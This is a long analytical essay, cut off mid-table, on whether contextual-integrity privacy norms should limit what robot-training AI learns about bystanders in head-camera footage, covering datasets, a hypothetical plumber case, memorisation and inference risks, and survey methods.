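# Should contextual privacy norms constrain what AI agents learn from first-person recordings?

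## First-person recordings, bystanders and contextual integrity

A first-person recording is video, often with sound and motion data, from a camera worn on the head or built into glasses. Researchers call this egocentric data. They first gathered it mostly to study how people cook, use tools and go about an ordinary day. Robot developers now want far more of it, because footage of human hands doing a job can replace some of the practice a robot would otherwise need. They hope to build embodied agents, which are AI systems that perceive and act in the physical world, such as household robots.

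The wearer of a head camera has usually agreed to the recording and often earns money from it. But the camera films whatever the wearer faces, including other people. A bystander is anyone in a recording who is neither the wearer nor involved in collecting it. Bystanders have typically not agreed to be recorded, and some will never learn that the recording exists.

What bystanders are owed depends on what privacy is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy is the flow of information according to the norms of its social context. A doctor can properly share a diagnosis with a nurse, for example, but not with an advertiser. For robot training, the theory raises the question of whether the norms of the setting where someone made a recording should limit what an agent learns from it.

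### From head camera to robot

Ego4D, a research dataset from 2022, holds 3,670 hours of daily life from 931 wearers in nine countries. *Egocentric-100K*, which Build AI released in 2025, holds 100,405 hours, about 27 times as much, from cameras on the heads of factory workers. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection with far less footage from each person than *Egocentric-100K*. Version 1.0 has 10,124 hours (the "100K" is a target) of skilled work from 12,227 wearers, half of whom recorded about 21 minutes or less. Reka, an AI company, pays people to film their own household routines and has put 10,865 raw hours online. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the industry in China is mobilising large populations to collect robot data.

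Some footage is collected without paying anyone to record it. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *HumanScale* that HumanNet, a collection from the web, contains a million hours of human activity, more than 800,000 of them first-person. For *Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of how robot learning scales with such data, researchers had about 120,000 hours of video available but pretrained on only 15,000. The published headcounts include camera wearers but not bystanders.

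HubEgo-100K illustrates the early steps from recording to robot. The wearer straps on a phone and does a named job, unscripted, at work or at home, while an app stores the video and motion-sensor readings. The file then goes to Hub Labs, the company that assembles the dataset, where software does nearly all of the reviewing. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, cut each recording down to the stretches in which the hands are doing the job, checking one frame per second for visible hands. For each clip, a model writes a short description and a longer instruction that lists the steps. Human reviewers can overrule the software where they check it. Ego4D, by contrast, relied on human narrators for its descriptions.

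Hub Labs also cuts out children, other people's faces and private text where its models detect them, and it removes the sound. It publishes what remains under a licence that allows any use, including commercial use, and automatically approves requests for access. Hugging Face, which hosts Egocentric-100K, counted 245,334 downloads of that dataset in one month.

Robot training needs a record of actions in a form that a robot could carry out, which human video lacks. Ma and colleagues therefore estimate the pose of the hands in each clip and translate it into where a robot's gripper would be and whether it would be open or shut. They call the results pseudo-action labels. In pretraining, the broad first phase of learning, their model goes through thousands of hours of such clips and learns to predict the movements that follow and the coming frames of video, including whatever they show besides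 hands. The model is then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of recordings from real robots, in this case 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks, to fit it to the arms and cameras of a particular machine. In deployment, the final phase, the robot works in rooms that no camera wearer filmed.

Pretraining on first-person video works well enough to give developers good reason to keep collecting it. Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data. Robots using the video-trained model had a success rate 52.5% higher in familiar conditions and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones. The video-trained model's prediction error on unfamiliar tasks also kept falling as the hours increased, from 0.0234 at 100 hours to 0.0204 at 5,000. The trend fit the formula *L* = *a* − *b* ln(*D*), where *L* is the error, *D* is the number of hours, and *a* and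 *b* are constants. Under this formula, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same amount, and the trend had not leveled off by 5,000 hours. Robot data is slow to collect by comparison. It took 50 people a year to produce the 350 hours in DROID, a well-known robot dataset.

Variety in training data may matter more than volume. Amirian and colleagues review an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which a robot learned to pour water from human demonstrations. Its score rose from 0.14 when the demonstrations came from one environment to 0.74 when they came from sixteen. However, that experiment used hand-held grippers, not head cameras. Another team in the same review, working with a fixed number of first-person clips, saw no consistent gain from more varied scenes alone. The evidence for head-camera video is therefore mixed, but Hub Labs has still built its dataset around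 variety, with 15,548 environments. Variety exposes more bystanders for the same amount of video, since a thousand hours spread across a thousand kitchens records a thousand households instead of one.

### A plumber in a client's kitchen

In a hypothetical case, a data company pays a plumber to wear a head camera at work. One morning, while he mends a leak in a client's kitchen, the client's father walks past behind him. The father's medicine is on the counter with its label facing the camera, and the microphone picks up a family argument in the next room. The plumber uploads the recording that evening, though nobody has asked the household about it.

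The case is invented but plausible. Trades done in homes account for 26.9% of the hours in HubEgo-100K, which includes people working at their own sewing tables and repair benches as well as tradespeople in clients' homes. Hub Labs's filters would probably keep much of this scene out of the published dataset, but the father's face, the label and the argument would still have reached whoever runs the filters.

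The client is also a bystander, because hiring a plumber does not make her a party to the data collection. If the label on the bottle has the father's name on it, a viewer can learn something about his health even if he never appears in the recording.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum first set out the theory at length in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), a law review article about surveillance in public places. She argued that the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about such surveillance, and she built her alternative on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres with their own standards of justice. The article distinguishes norms of appropriateness, which govern what people may or must reveal in a given context, from norms of distribution, which govern where the information may travel. Zimmer (2005) explains in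 *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that in a medical context it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary. The plumber's case mainly concerns distribution, since there was nothing odd about leaving medicine on a kitchen counter.

Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) defines a context as a structured social setting with its own activities, roles, relationships, power structures, norms and purposes. Healthcare and education are contexts. Healthcare has roles such as doctor and patient, activities such as examinations, and the purpose of curing people. Each context has flow norms, which are shared expectations about which information flows are appropriate. Nissenbaum (2013) describes an information flow by five parameters: the *type* of information, its *subject*, the *sender*, the *recipient* and the *transmission principle*, which is the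 condition under which the information passes.

The least familiar of these, the transmission principle, is the condition under which information may pass, such as confidentiality, consent, need, legal compulsion or sale. The textbook section *6.6.3 Privacy* in Bit by Bit gives the example that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object strongly if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. The information is the same in both cases, but the recipient and the transmission principle differ. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, adds that consent, which dominates most discussion of privacy, is only one of an endless number of transmission principles.

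With the blanks filled in, the plumber's glance at the medicine and his upload of the recording look like this:

| Parameter | The plumber sees the medicine | The plumber uploads the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The client's father | The client's father |
| Sender | The household, by leaving the bottle in view | The plumber |
| Recipient | The plumber, as a tradesman on a job | The data company, then anyone to whom it passes the footage |
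| Information type | Which medicine the father takes, at a glance | The same fact in a lasting image, together with his face, his home and the sound of the argument |
| Transmission principle | Discretion: the plumber sees what the job puts in front of him and keeps it to himself | Sale: the plumber earns a fee and the company may keep and copy the file |

Only the subject is the same in both columns. The entry for discretion is a guess about what most people expect of plumbers. It doesn't seem far-fetched, and a survey could test it.

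Nissenbaum warns against treating a place, such as the kitchen in this case, as the context. Places are loosely associated with contexts, as hospitals are with healthcare, but a context is made up of roles, activities and purposes. The plumber's visit belongs to home repair, the argument next door to family life, and the medicine to family life and, indirectly, healthcare. One head-mounted camera records all of these at once, and the upload brings them into a trade in training data that has its own roles and purposes. An evaluator therefore has to consider the plumber's visit, the medicine and the argument separately, and may reach different conclusions about each.

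The theory's five parameters may also be too few. The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who helped turn the theory into formal logic, has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth for the *use* of the information, because American rules on health and financial privacy often mention it. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. An undated guide to the theory by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, still lists five, though it says that flow norms also specify purposes. Use matters for robot training because a repair firm might keep the plumber's video to settle a dispute over the bill, or it might train a robot on it. When the same firm is the recipient in both cases, the five parameters differ only if the transmission principle states the purpose ("for resolving complaints only").

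Nissenbaum's claims for contextual integrity have grown over time. Nissenbaum (2007) presented it as a framework for evaluating information flows and expressly not as a full definition of privacy, but by 2019 she was writing of privacy "defined as" contextual integrity. The more modest version is enough for questions about robot training. Contextual integrity has become the standard theory in the field. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025), which criticizes the theory, treats it as the dominant academic account.

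### Departures from norms, and how to justify them

Contextual integrity includes a two-stage test. An evaluator first compares an information flow with the entrenched norms of its context, which are the norms people already live by. If the flow departs from them, the practice is presumed wrong, which the 2010 book calls a prima facie violation. The evaluator then asks whether the new practice might be morally better than the old one, and a strong enough case that it is defeats the presumption.

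Nissenbaum favours entrenched norms because they probably reflect a compromise among many interests, worked out over a long time. Critics answer that the powerful have had the most influence over that compromise, and she admits this is possible. She does not stop at the first stage because a theory that condemned every departure from existing norms would be hopelessly conservative and would leave no way to criticise a bad norm.

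Nissenbaum (2019) groups the considerations at the second stage under three headings: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the context itself. The third is distinctive. For example, doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials, which breaks with strict patient confidentiality. Nissenbaum accepts this practice because it serves the aims of healthcare, not because it trades one patient's interests against everyone else's. The same reasoning counts against selling medical records to employers, since patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which would make healthcare less effective.

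Under the test, the plumber's upload looks like a departure, for the reasons in the table. As for interests, the plumber gains a fee, the data company gains a product, and people who one day own a capable robot also benefit, perhaps including old men who need help around the kitchen. The father gets nothing from the transaction and risks strangers learning about his illness. As for values, he had no say, and the people who profit do not bear that risk.

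The purposes of home repair give reasons both for and against recording. The trade depends on people letting strangers into their homes without first clearing every surface. If householders expected to be recorded, some would hide things or put off the repair. But if the recordings helped produce a robot that could mend leaks cheaply, they would serve those purposes very well.

So the verdict on the recording as a whole is open, but less so for its individual parts. A robot has to see the pipe to learn to mend it, but it learns nothing about plumbing from the family argument. A kitchen robot may well have to learn what medicine bottles look like, but it doesn't need to learn whose they are. Someone fully convinced of the benefits of household robots can still find no justification for those parts of the information flow.

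A defender of the upload could also reply that no norm covers it. Plumbers did not wear cameras until recently, so perhaps there was never an expectation to breach. In the guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, comparing a flow with the norms can lead to a finding of conformance, a breach, or a "lacuna", where no existing norm applies. A practice that falls in a lacuna also goes on to the second stage, so the upload would still have to be evaluated.

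On a natural reading, the burden of proof does change, since there is no entrenched norm for the presumption to protect. But whether a norm counts as entrenched depends largely on how broadly one describes it. A norm that plumbers do not upload head-camera footage is too new to be entrenched, but the upload breaches an old norm that people who come into your home to do a job do not pass on what they see there.

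### Secrecy, control and private places

Older accounts of privacy apply differently to the kitchen. Shmatikov's course slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, include two classic definitions. Ruth Gavison defines privacy as a limitation of other people's access to an individual, while Charles Fried defines it as the control we have over information about ourselves.

Gavison's definition is close to the everyday idea of privacy as secrecy. If privacy were only secrecy, the father's medicine would have stopped being private when the plumber saw it, and the upload would take nothing more from him. A view that counts each extra viewer as a further loss does better because it makes the upload worse than the glance, but it also counts the glance as a loss, along with every conversation between a patient and a nurse. Nissenbaum thinks this makes privacy hard to defend. If every flow of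 information reduces privacy, then privacy has to give way whenever information is useful, which is nearly always. On her account, an appropriate flow does not reduce privacy, so there is no loss to weigh against the information's usefulness.

Not everyone who works with the theory accepts this. At a 2026 meeting on contextual integrity, Sophia Wushanley argued that privacy disputes are usually about whether to stop a flow of information (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider 2026, *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*). She suggested accepting that privacy often restricts information sharing, and weighing privacy openly against other goods. The disagreement matters little in the plumber's case. One can object to the upload because it violates the father's privacy or because it reduces his privacy without good reason.

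Under Fried's definition, the upload violates the father's privacy because he did not choose it. It may well violate contextual integrity too, but the two accounts disagree in other cases. Taxpayers must report their income to the revenue service, and legislators must let voters see how they vote, yet Nissenbaum finds no loss of privacy in either case. Even with consent, a flow of information can be improper. Writing about websites in 2011, Nissenbaum called for substantive norms on what sites may collect and with whom they may share it. Individual control is also hard to apply to information that belongs to several people. The family argument has at least two parties, and if one would gladly share the recording while the other would be mortified, a theory of individual control needs a way to decide whose choice counts.

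This depends on the difference between norms and preferences. A preference is what one person wants done with information. The father may be a private man, or he may not care who knows about his blood pressure. A flow norm is something a community shares, so it still applies even if he doesn't care, just as one patient's openness doesn't release doctors from confidentiality.

The remaining rival view distinguishes public places from private ones. It gives a clear answer when the plumber records in a kitchen, which is private, but a bad one when the next job is in a café, because it implies that the customers there have nothing to complain about. Nissenbaum developed her theory largely to resist that inference. Defenders of video cameras in public places often argue that any passer-by could see the same things. She replies that a camera removes reciprocity, since the people it films can no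 longer see who is watching them, and she insists in her 2010 book that "public" does not mean "up for grabs". A head camera is an intermediate case, because the customers can see the wearer but not the data company, the annotators or the people who download the dataset.

### The argument for constraining what agents learn

Put together, these ideas yield an argument with four premises.

1. Training an agent on first-person recordings moves information about bystanders.
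2. That movement departs from the flow norms of the setting in which the wearer made the recording.
3. Such departures are wrong unless someone can justify them.
4. It is possible to hold agents and their makers to these norms.

Therefore, the norms should constrain what agents learn from first-person recordings.

Each premise needs a different kind of support. The plumber's upload clearly moves information about the father, but it is much less clear that training does, because training produces a long list of numbers rather than a film of a kitchen. If only the upload moves information, the norms would restrict what companies collect and share, but not learning itself. The claim that training departs from existing norms is a factual one about what people expect, and it might hold for the medicine but not for the pipe. The claim that departures need justifying is Nissenbaum's presumption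 in favour of entrenched norms, so any flaw in that presumption is also a flaw in this premise.

The last premise depends partly on the technical question of whether anyone can write the norms down, train a model to follow them and check the result. It mentions makers as well as agents because the word "agent" can obscure who is acting and whose interests an AI system serves, a recurring theme on the 2026 symposium's opening panel, which included Nissenbaum. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider also record a worry that such systems complicate the roles of sender and receiver. A robot that describes the father's medicine to a visitor is in an obvious sense the sender of that information, but the company that trained the robot chose the footage and is the one that can answer for that choice.

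The conclusion follows only for departures that nobody has justified. A developer could grant all four premises and still maintain that cheap and capable household robots justify the whole practice. The argument then works only if that defence fails for at least some of what the recordings contain, as it seems to for the label on the bottle. "Constrain" could also mean keeping the father out of the training data, including him but ensuring that the model retains nothing about him in particular, or allowing the model to retain such information but preventing the finished robot from disclosing it. These requirements differ greatly in how much they demand of developers, and an argument for the weakest does not establish the strongest.

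## Whether training a model counts as an information flow

According to Premise 1, training on the plumber's footage moves information about the client's father, beyond what the upload has already moved. Nissenbaum chose "flow" as a neutral word for the passage of information from one party to another, because words such as "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. By that definition, training counts as a flow about the father only if it passes information about him to some party.

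In the broad sense, "training" covers the whole process from raw footage to finished robot. That process includes information flows by any definition, since reviewers open clips to check the software's descriptions and anyone who downloads the dataset can play it. The dispute is about training in the narrow sense, the step in which a computer runs a clip through the model, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the error a little smaller. After enough repetitions, the company could delete the video and keep only the weights. If training in this sense transfers no information about the father, a developer who kept everyone from watching the footage would have no flow to justify.

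### Four kinds of learning

A model trained on a recording of the plumber's morning might learn a *skill*, such as how hard to grip a pipe fitting and which way to turn it. This is information about fittings and, to a small extent, about the plumber who demonstrated the skill. The father who walks past contributes nothing to it, and people who later use the robot learn nothing about him from how it holds a wrench. The company and its reviewers may have seen him, but that doesn't depend on whether they trained a model.

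The model might also learn a *regularity* about people in general, such as that older people often keep their medicine in the kitchen. A household robot needs many of these, and the father's kitchen is one case among thousands. If the regularity would have come out the same without him, nobody can learn anything about him in particular from it. Differential privacy states this idea as a mathematical bound. The regularity can still be used to learn about others. On Nissenbaum's account, finding patterns in a dataset and applying them to people who were never in it is a standard way to get new data from old. If a robot concludes that its new owner probably keeps pills by the kettle, that information is about the owner, though the father's recording helped produce it.

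The third possibility is a *fact about a particular person*, such as the name of the drug the father takes. If the model retains the fact in a recoverable form, then information about the father has passed to whoever can recover it, which might be the company's engineers, another firm that licenses the model, or a customer who happens to ask the right question. This memorisation is the clearest case of a flow through training.

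Finally, the model might gain an *ability to infer* such facts from new footage. Suppose it learns from many recordings to recognise a drug by the shape and colour of its box, or a past stroke by the way someone walks. This ability need not include any record of the father. But a robot working in someone else's home can use it to infer a medical condition from a brief view, and whoever controls the robot receives the result. The bystander with a complaint is then usually not the person in the training footage, although it could be the father again if the repair firm sends a robot next time.

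### Who receives the information

In contextual integrity, senders and recipients are people or institutions acting in some role, such as doctor, teacher or customer. This gives a reason not to count the model itself as a recipient. If it were one, training would always be a flow, because every clip goes into the model. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that apply the theory to language models and found that most had dropped essential parts of it. All nine used laws, general directives or people's preferences in place of actual norms, and none carried out the second stage of the test, judging whether a departure from the norms is justified. They say another common shortcut is to treat a language-model agent as a sender without specifying its role.

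A model in training has no role, such as a job in the household, and owes nobody discretion, so it resembles a filing cabinet more than a clerk. A finished robot may be different, because a family might come to treat it as a cleaner or a carer, and people have expectations about what a carer passes on. The nine works all concern chatbots and agents in use, so they offer little help in deciding what information moves during training.

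*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that training a model for public use on text that was not meant for the public violates the expectations under which people wrote it. On this account, the recipient is the public that will use the model, and the model is the channel. In one example, Alice texts a friend about her divorce and the friend mentions it to a third person, so deleting all of Alice's messages from the dataset still leaves her divorce in it. The client's father is in a similar position, because his medicine appears in a recording that belongs to someone else.

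Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. An equivalent rule for first-person video would exclude nearly everything filmed inside a home. But their argument depends largely on the risk that a model will expose what it has memorised, so it is much weaker where that risk is absent. They also point out that people memorise secrets constantly and protect them by judging when to speak. In principle a robot could do the same, though in 2022 Brown and colleagues thought no existing method could give a model that judgement.

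### The objection that nobody reads the weights

A developer can accept all of this and still reject premise 1. Nobody reads a model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. If a bystander's footage only improved a robot's grip, nobody has learned anything about that bystander, and nobody could tell if the company retrained the model without the clip. A follower of Nissenbaum can't reply that the footage would have been better left where it was, because Nissenbaum doesn't presume that information should be held back. The objection therefore succeeds when the model has learned only a skill.

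People do sometimes object to this kind of learning. Brown and colleagues mention Crisis Text Line, an American helpline for people in distress, which admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. The company presumably wanted its models to learn how to talk to upset customers, which is a skill and not a fact about any texter. Brown and colleagues nevertheless regard sharing any data from such a helpline as a violation of privacy. Contextual integrity supports their view, but on the grounds that the conversations were passed from a helpline to a business, regardless of what the business learned from them.

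Even if no employee had ever read those conversations, a texter might still resent that their words from the worst night of their life had gone into a commercial product. This complaint is serious, but it is about use, which the theory's five parameters capture only as a condition on the original transfer.

Training could also happen without transferring any footage. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that a discussion at the 2026 symposium covered norms for tools that compute on data without moving it. In the plumber's case, such a tool could run the training step on his phone, send the company only the changes to the model's weights, and then delete the video. The company would never receive footage of the father's face or the label on his medicine. Whether it received any information about him would depend on what the weight changes contained.

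### What models retain

Brown and colleagues review evidence that a model's weights can contain personal information from its training data. Researchers attacking GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, recovered one person's full name, address and phone number. Larger versions of the model had memorised more. Language models are especially likely to memorise unusual examples, which are often the ones that carry a privacy risk. A related attack, membership inference, establishes only that a particular record was in the training data, but that can be damaging if everyone in the data has the same disease.

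When researchers trained models on clinical notes and had them generate sentences, more than 4% of the sentences that named a patient also gave a condition that the patient had. Many patients share common conditions, so some of those matches could be luck, and the figure is weak evidence of memorisation unless one knows how often chance alone would produce a match. MIT IMES's *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk* describes research from 2025 in which newer models trained on de-identified health records could still memorise information about particular patients. The researchers recommend testing such models with targeted prompts and judging any leak by whether it compromises a patient's privacy in a healthcare setting.

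These experiments all used text or medical records. None tested a robot policy, the software that turns a robot's camera images into movement. There are reasons to expect both more and less leakage from a policy. One reason to expect more is that a dataset built for variety contains many scenes that occur only once, and these resemble the unusual examples that language models tend to memorise. Some researchers also think that a model has to memorise part of its training data to do well on rare cases, and homes contain many of them.

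However, a policy that outputs only a gripper's position gives an attacker very little information. Even if its weights encoded the words on the medicine label, an attacker would struggle to recover them from the arm's movements. The risk is easier to see in models with richer outputs. Ma and colleagues' pretrained model also learned to predict future video frames, and a model that can generate the next frame of a kitchen might be able to generate the person standing in it. Similarly, a robot that describes its surroundings in words could repeat a name. The results from language models are a good reason to test these kinds of robot models, but they don't measure how often such models would leak.

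It is also unclear whether information has flowed when a model retains a fact that nobody has yet extracted. Brown and colleagues warn that attacks only improve, so a model that resists today's attacks may not resist next year's. Releasing the weights of a model that has memorised the father's prescription is like posting a document online, which publishes it even if no one opens the page, because anyone may try to extract the prescription. Keeping the weights in-house and selling a robot that can only move its arm is more like keeping the document in a locked office. The information has then gone no further than the company, which already had it from the upload.

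### What models can infer

A model that has not memorised anyone can still reveal facts about people in the recordings it processes. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can infer from first-person video about the wearer, whose face the camera does not normally show. They used 5,625 clips from Ego-Exo4D, a collection with 839 participants, and 4,000 clips from Charades-Ego, for which 112 people recorded themselves at home. Both collections also include footage of the same activities filmed from outside, which paid annotators used to label each wearer's apparent gender, race and age.

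The benchmark has seven tasks. In three, a model classifies the wearer by gender, race or age. In two, it searches for other clips of the same wearer, one among first-person videos and one among videos taken from outside. In the last two, it searches for clips from the same place and for an outside video of the same moment. The table gives the best results on Ego-Exo4D. For the classification tasks, the baseline reflects how common each group is in the data. For the search tasks, the baseline is random chance, and the score is the share of searches in which the model's first choice was right.

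| Task | Baseline | Best off-the-shelf model | Best model after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.74% | 73.15% | 71.81% |
| Race | 54.17% | 65.36% | 72.01% |
| Age group | 79.48% | 79.64% | 80.72% |
| Same wearer, first-person clips | 0.57% | 4.85% | 81.25% |
| Same wearer, outside clips | 0.57% | 7.31% | 50.31% |
| Same place | not given | 28.64% | 89.21% |
| Same moment | 0.09% | 1.96% | 15.43% |

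The two columns of model results correspond to the first two of four kinds of attacker. The first has only a publicly available model, and the second can also train it on labelled clips. The third has a pool of outside footage in which the wearer may appear. It searches the pool for people who seem to match the wearer, classifies them, and combines those answers with the answer from the first-person clip. This method raised one model's accuracy on gender from 63.87% to 78.95%. It often helps even when the search finds the wrong person, because the first match had the right gender 82% of the time. The fourth also knows which clips share a wearer, but this information made the guesses about race and age from first-person video less accurate.

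The results for off-the-shelf models are less alarming than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract gives their accuracy as 70–80% for identity, scene, gender and race, but in the detailed results the models identified the right wearer less than 8% of the time and the right place less than 29% of the time. Their accuracy of nearly 80% on age is almost the same as the baseline.

Further training had a much larger effect, raising the success rate at matching first-person clips of the same wearer from under 5% to over 81%. On Charades-Ego, which supplied none of the training clips, the rate was still 72.48%. So training on recordings of one group of people can teach a model to recognise people in another group. This has little effect on the privacy of the people in the training clips, but it may greatly reduce the privacy of those in the new clips.

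EgoPrivacy does not measure what footage reveals about bystanders. Its results for third-person video are perhaps a better guide to their exposure than its first-person results, because a bystander's face and body are often in view. On third-person video, the best off-the-shelf models identified gender 91.59% of the time and race 71.53% of the time, well above their scores on first-person clips. But those cameras were there to film the participant, whereas the father only crosses the back of the shot, so the figures may overstate what a model could infer about him.

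Contextual integrity treats an inferred fact as a separate piece of information that needs its own evaluation. Nissenbaum rejects the argument, often made by companies, that obtaining data properly entitles them to draw any conclusions they like from it. She argues that if the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, inferring it from a list of friends still violates those norms. By the same reasoning, a family that lets a robot see the kitchen counter has not thereby agreed to let it diagnose them.

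The implications for training data are less direct. Nissenbaum compares dangerous inferences to bombs made from fertiliser. The ingredients are harmless and useful, but American officials proposed in 2011 to make large purchasers of ammonium nitrate register because it can be used in bombs. Similarly, one could restrict the use of footage to train a model to detect illness from the way people walk, even if every clip is innocuous. That restriction would protect the people the model later observes, and those in the clips would benefit only incidentally.

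Evidence would also be needed that the model can actually make such inferences. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) criticises the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", which leads some scholars to give up on protecting particular types of data. It argues that developers often make such inferences look possible by forcing a complex concept to fit data that represent it badly, a practice it calls conceptual overfitting. The age results in EgoPrivacy suggest a simpler reason for caution, since a high score may reflect only the make-up of the dataset.

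*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues more broadly that contextual integrity covers only data with an obvious meaning, and so misses both fine-grained data and inferences. This is only half right, because the theory can evaluate an inference once somebody can say what has been inferred, as the Facebook case shows. But Nissenbaum concedes that it struggles with what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks and raw sensor readings, because people have no norms about things that mean nothing to them. A manufacturer of smart building controls once insisted to researchers that privacy was irrelevant to its product, which recorded only temperature, light and motion, but such readings can reveal where people are.

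The motion data from a head-mounted phone are primitives of this kind. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that identified wearers from the way they move their heads, even though the data look like meaningless numbers. Model weights are an even harder case because often even the developer cannot say what they mean. Nissenbaum does not think society should wait for clear breaches to come to light. She argues that companies that profit from inferences usually have a good idea of what they can derive, so they should have to show that the results do no harm.

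### Whether a general-purpose model has a purpose

Many developers want a single model they can adapt to different jobs. The same pretrained weights could end up in a kitchen robot, a hospital porter or a security patrol. If a developer does not yet know how the model will be used, it may seem impossible to judge whether training it on the plumber's footage is appropriate.

Jiunn-Tyng Yeh, Margot Hanley and Yan Shvartzshnaider raised this problem at the 2026 symposium, in an analysis of a foundation model for sleep. Developers train a foundation model broadly so that they can later adapt it to many tasks. According to the summary by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, biomedical foundation models often combine data that people gave in different settings, for different purposes and under different consent rules. Perhaps nobody knows all the future uses when the data are collected, and a model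 meant to improve sleep could later inform insurers' estimates of risk. The analysis presents contextual integrity as a promising way to evaluate such uses, but the summary includes no verdict on any of them.

SleepFM, a published model of the same type, shows how far the use of recordings can drift from their original purpose. Its developers trained it on more than 585,000 hours of overnight recordings from about 65,000 people, and it predicts conditions including dementia and heart attacks, according to HealthDay's *multimodal sleep foundation model can predict risk for 130 conditions* (2026). Someone who spent a night in a laboratory because of snoring would hardly have expected to help build a predictor of dementia. Most might be glad for a doctor to use such a tool, but much less glad for an insurer to use it.

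Shvartzshnaider and Duddu hold that an analysis is inconclusive if it omits any of the five parameters. Purposes enter the theory mainly as part of one parameter, the transmission principle. An unknown purpose does not leave that parameter unspecified, because permission to use data for anything is still a condition that one can describe and judge. Under Hub Labs's open licence, for instance, the recipient is anyone who asks, and the transmission principle places no limit on purpose. An evaluator can compare those terms with the discretion that people expect of a plumber without knowing what any future robot will do.

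The developer has more trouble with the lack of a purpose at the second stage, because it has to justify a departure from the norms by pointing to benefits, and it can't show any for an unspecified use. If a company defends its collection by describing robots that help elderly people at home, it has named a purpose, and it cannot use the same defence when it sells the model to a firm that watches warehouse staff.

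Naming a purpose is not enough, because a company can define it as broadly as it likes. Noah Apthorpe raised this weakness at the symposium when discussing data minimisation, the principle that organisations should collect only what their purpose requires. If the purpose is "building a general-purpose robot", almost any footage could count as necessary. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes a second limitation, that the legal idea of purpose does not match contextual integrity's wider concern with who is involved, what type of information they handle and on what conditions. For example, two robots might both exist to clean kitchens, while only one sends its video to the manufacturer.

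When data or models change hands, limits on what they may be used for are also easy to lose. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) finds that once researchers release brain recordings, the rules under which they collected them no longer apply. Such moves are common. At the symposium, Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss described an analysis of 52 research proposals at Stanford, in which 17 of the 23 information flows they identified crossed from one context to another. Only 19 of the proposals explicitly discussed privacy. A sensible response is to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer first trains it, and again whenever it goes to a new recipient or is used for a new kind of job.

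### The scope of the first premise

In the broad sense, Premise 1 is true of nearly all current training, because the company and its contractors receive footage of bystanders before any learning begins. In the narrow sense, it is true when the model retains a fact about a bystander that someone with access to the model could recover, but false when the model keeps only a skill or a general pattern that would have been the same without that bystander. An ability to infer facts leads to information flows later, when someone uses the agent, and those flows concern the people it observes then. Norms about those flows give a reason to limit what an agent learns, to protect people who may never appear in its training data.

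A developer cannot easily limit a model to learning harmless things. The adjustments that teach it to follow the plumber's hands may also store something about the father behind him, particularly if the model has to predict whole frames of video. Whether this happens depends on the model, and the developer is usually best placed to find out. Cutting the father out of the clip before training would make this much less of a concern without reducing what the model learns about the pipe.

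## What surveys show about the norms for recording bystanders

Premise 2 is that training on footage of bystanders departs from the flow norms of the setting where the wearer recorded it. In the plumber's case, this rests so far on a guess that householders expect a tradesman to keep what he sees to himself. Social scientists have a method for testing such guesses. Nobody seems to have applied it to a plumber with a head camera, but several studies have looked at situations similar enough to be useful.

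### How a vignette survey works

Asking people whether they value privacy reveals little about which information flows they would object to, because almost everyone says yes. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users how strongly they agreed that privacy is important, and the average answer was 88.7 out of 100.

A vignette survey reveals more by asking people to judge short scenarios whose details vary. Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum used the method to study contextual integrity in 2016, and Noah Apthorpe and colleagues applied it to smart-home devices in 2018. Researchers write a template with blanks for some or all of the theory's parameters, such as who receives the information and on what condition. A computer fills the blanks at random, and participants rate how acceptable each version is.

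In the survey by Tran and colleagues, the template described someone sharing the participant's own ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked for consent. Each participant rated 30 versions for appropriateness on a scale from 0 to 100, which gave 9,000 ratings. Because chance fills the blanks, the versions in which nobody told the user about the data collection resemble the others in every other respect, on average. A difference in mean rating between the two groups is therefore an estimate of how much it matters to tell people. Researchers usually estimate all the effects together, with a model of this form:

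*rating = baseline + effects of the details + the participant's own leaning + chance*

The third term allows for people who rate everything high or everything low. The baseline, 41.38, is the predicted rating when an American hospital receives all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience with AI, and someone has asked the user for consent, anonymised the conversations and removed identifying details. The calculation below changes one detail at a time until the scenario is a little more like the plumber's upload.

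| Change to the scenario | Effect | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 41.38 |
| A big technology company receives the data instead of a hospital | +1.28 | 42.66 |
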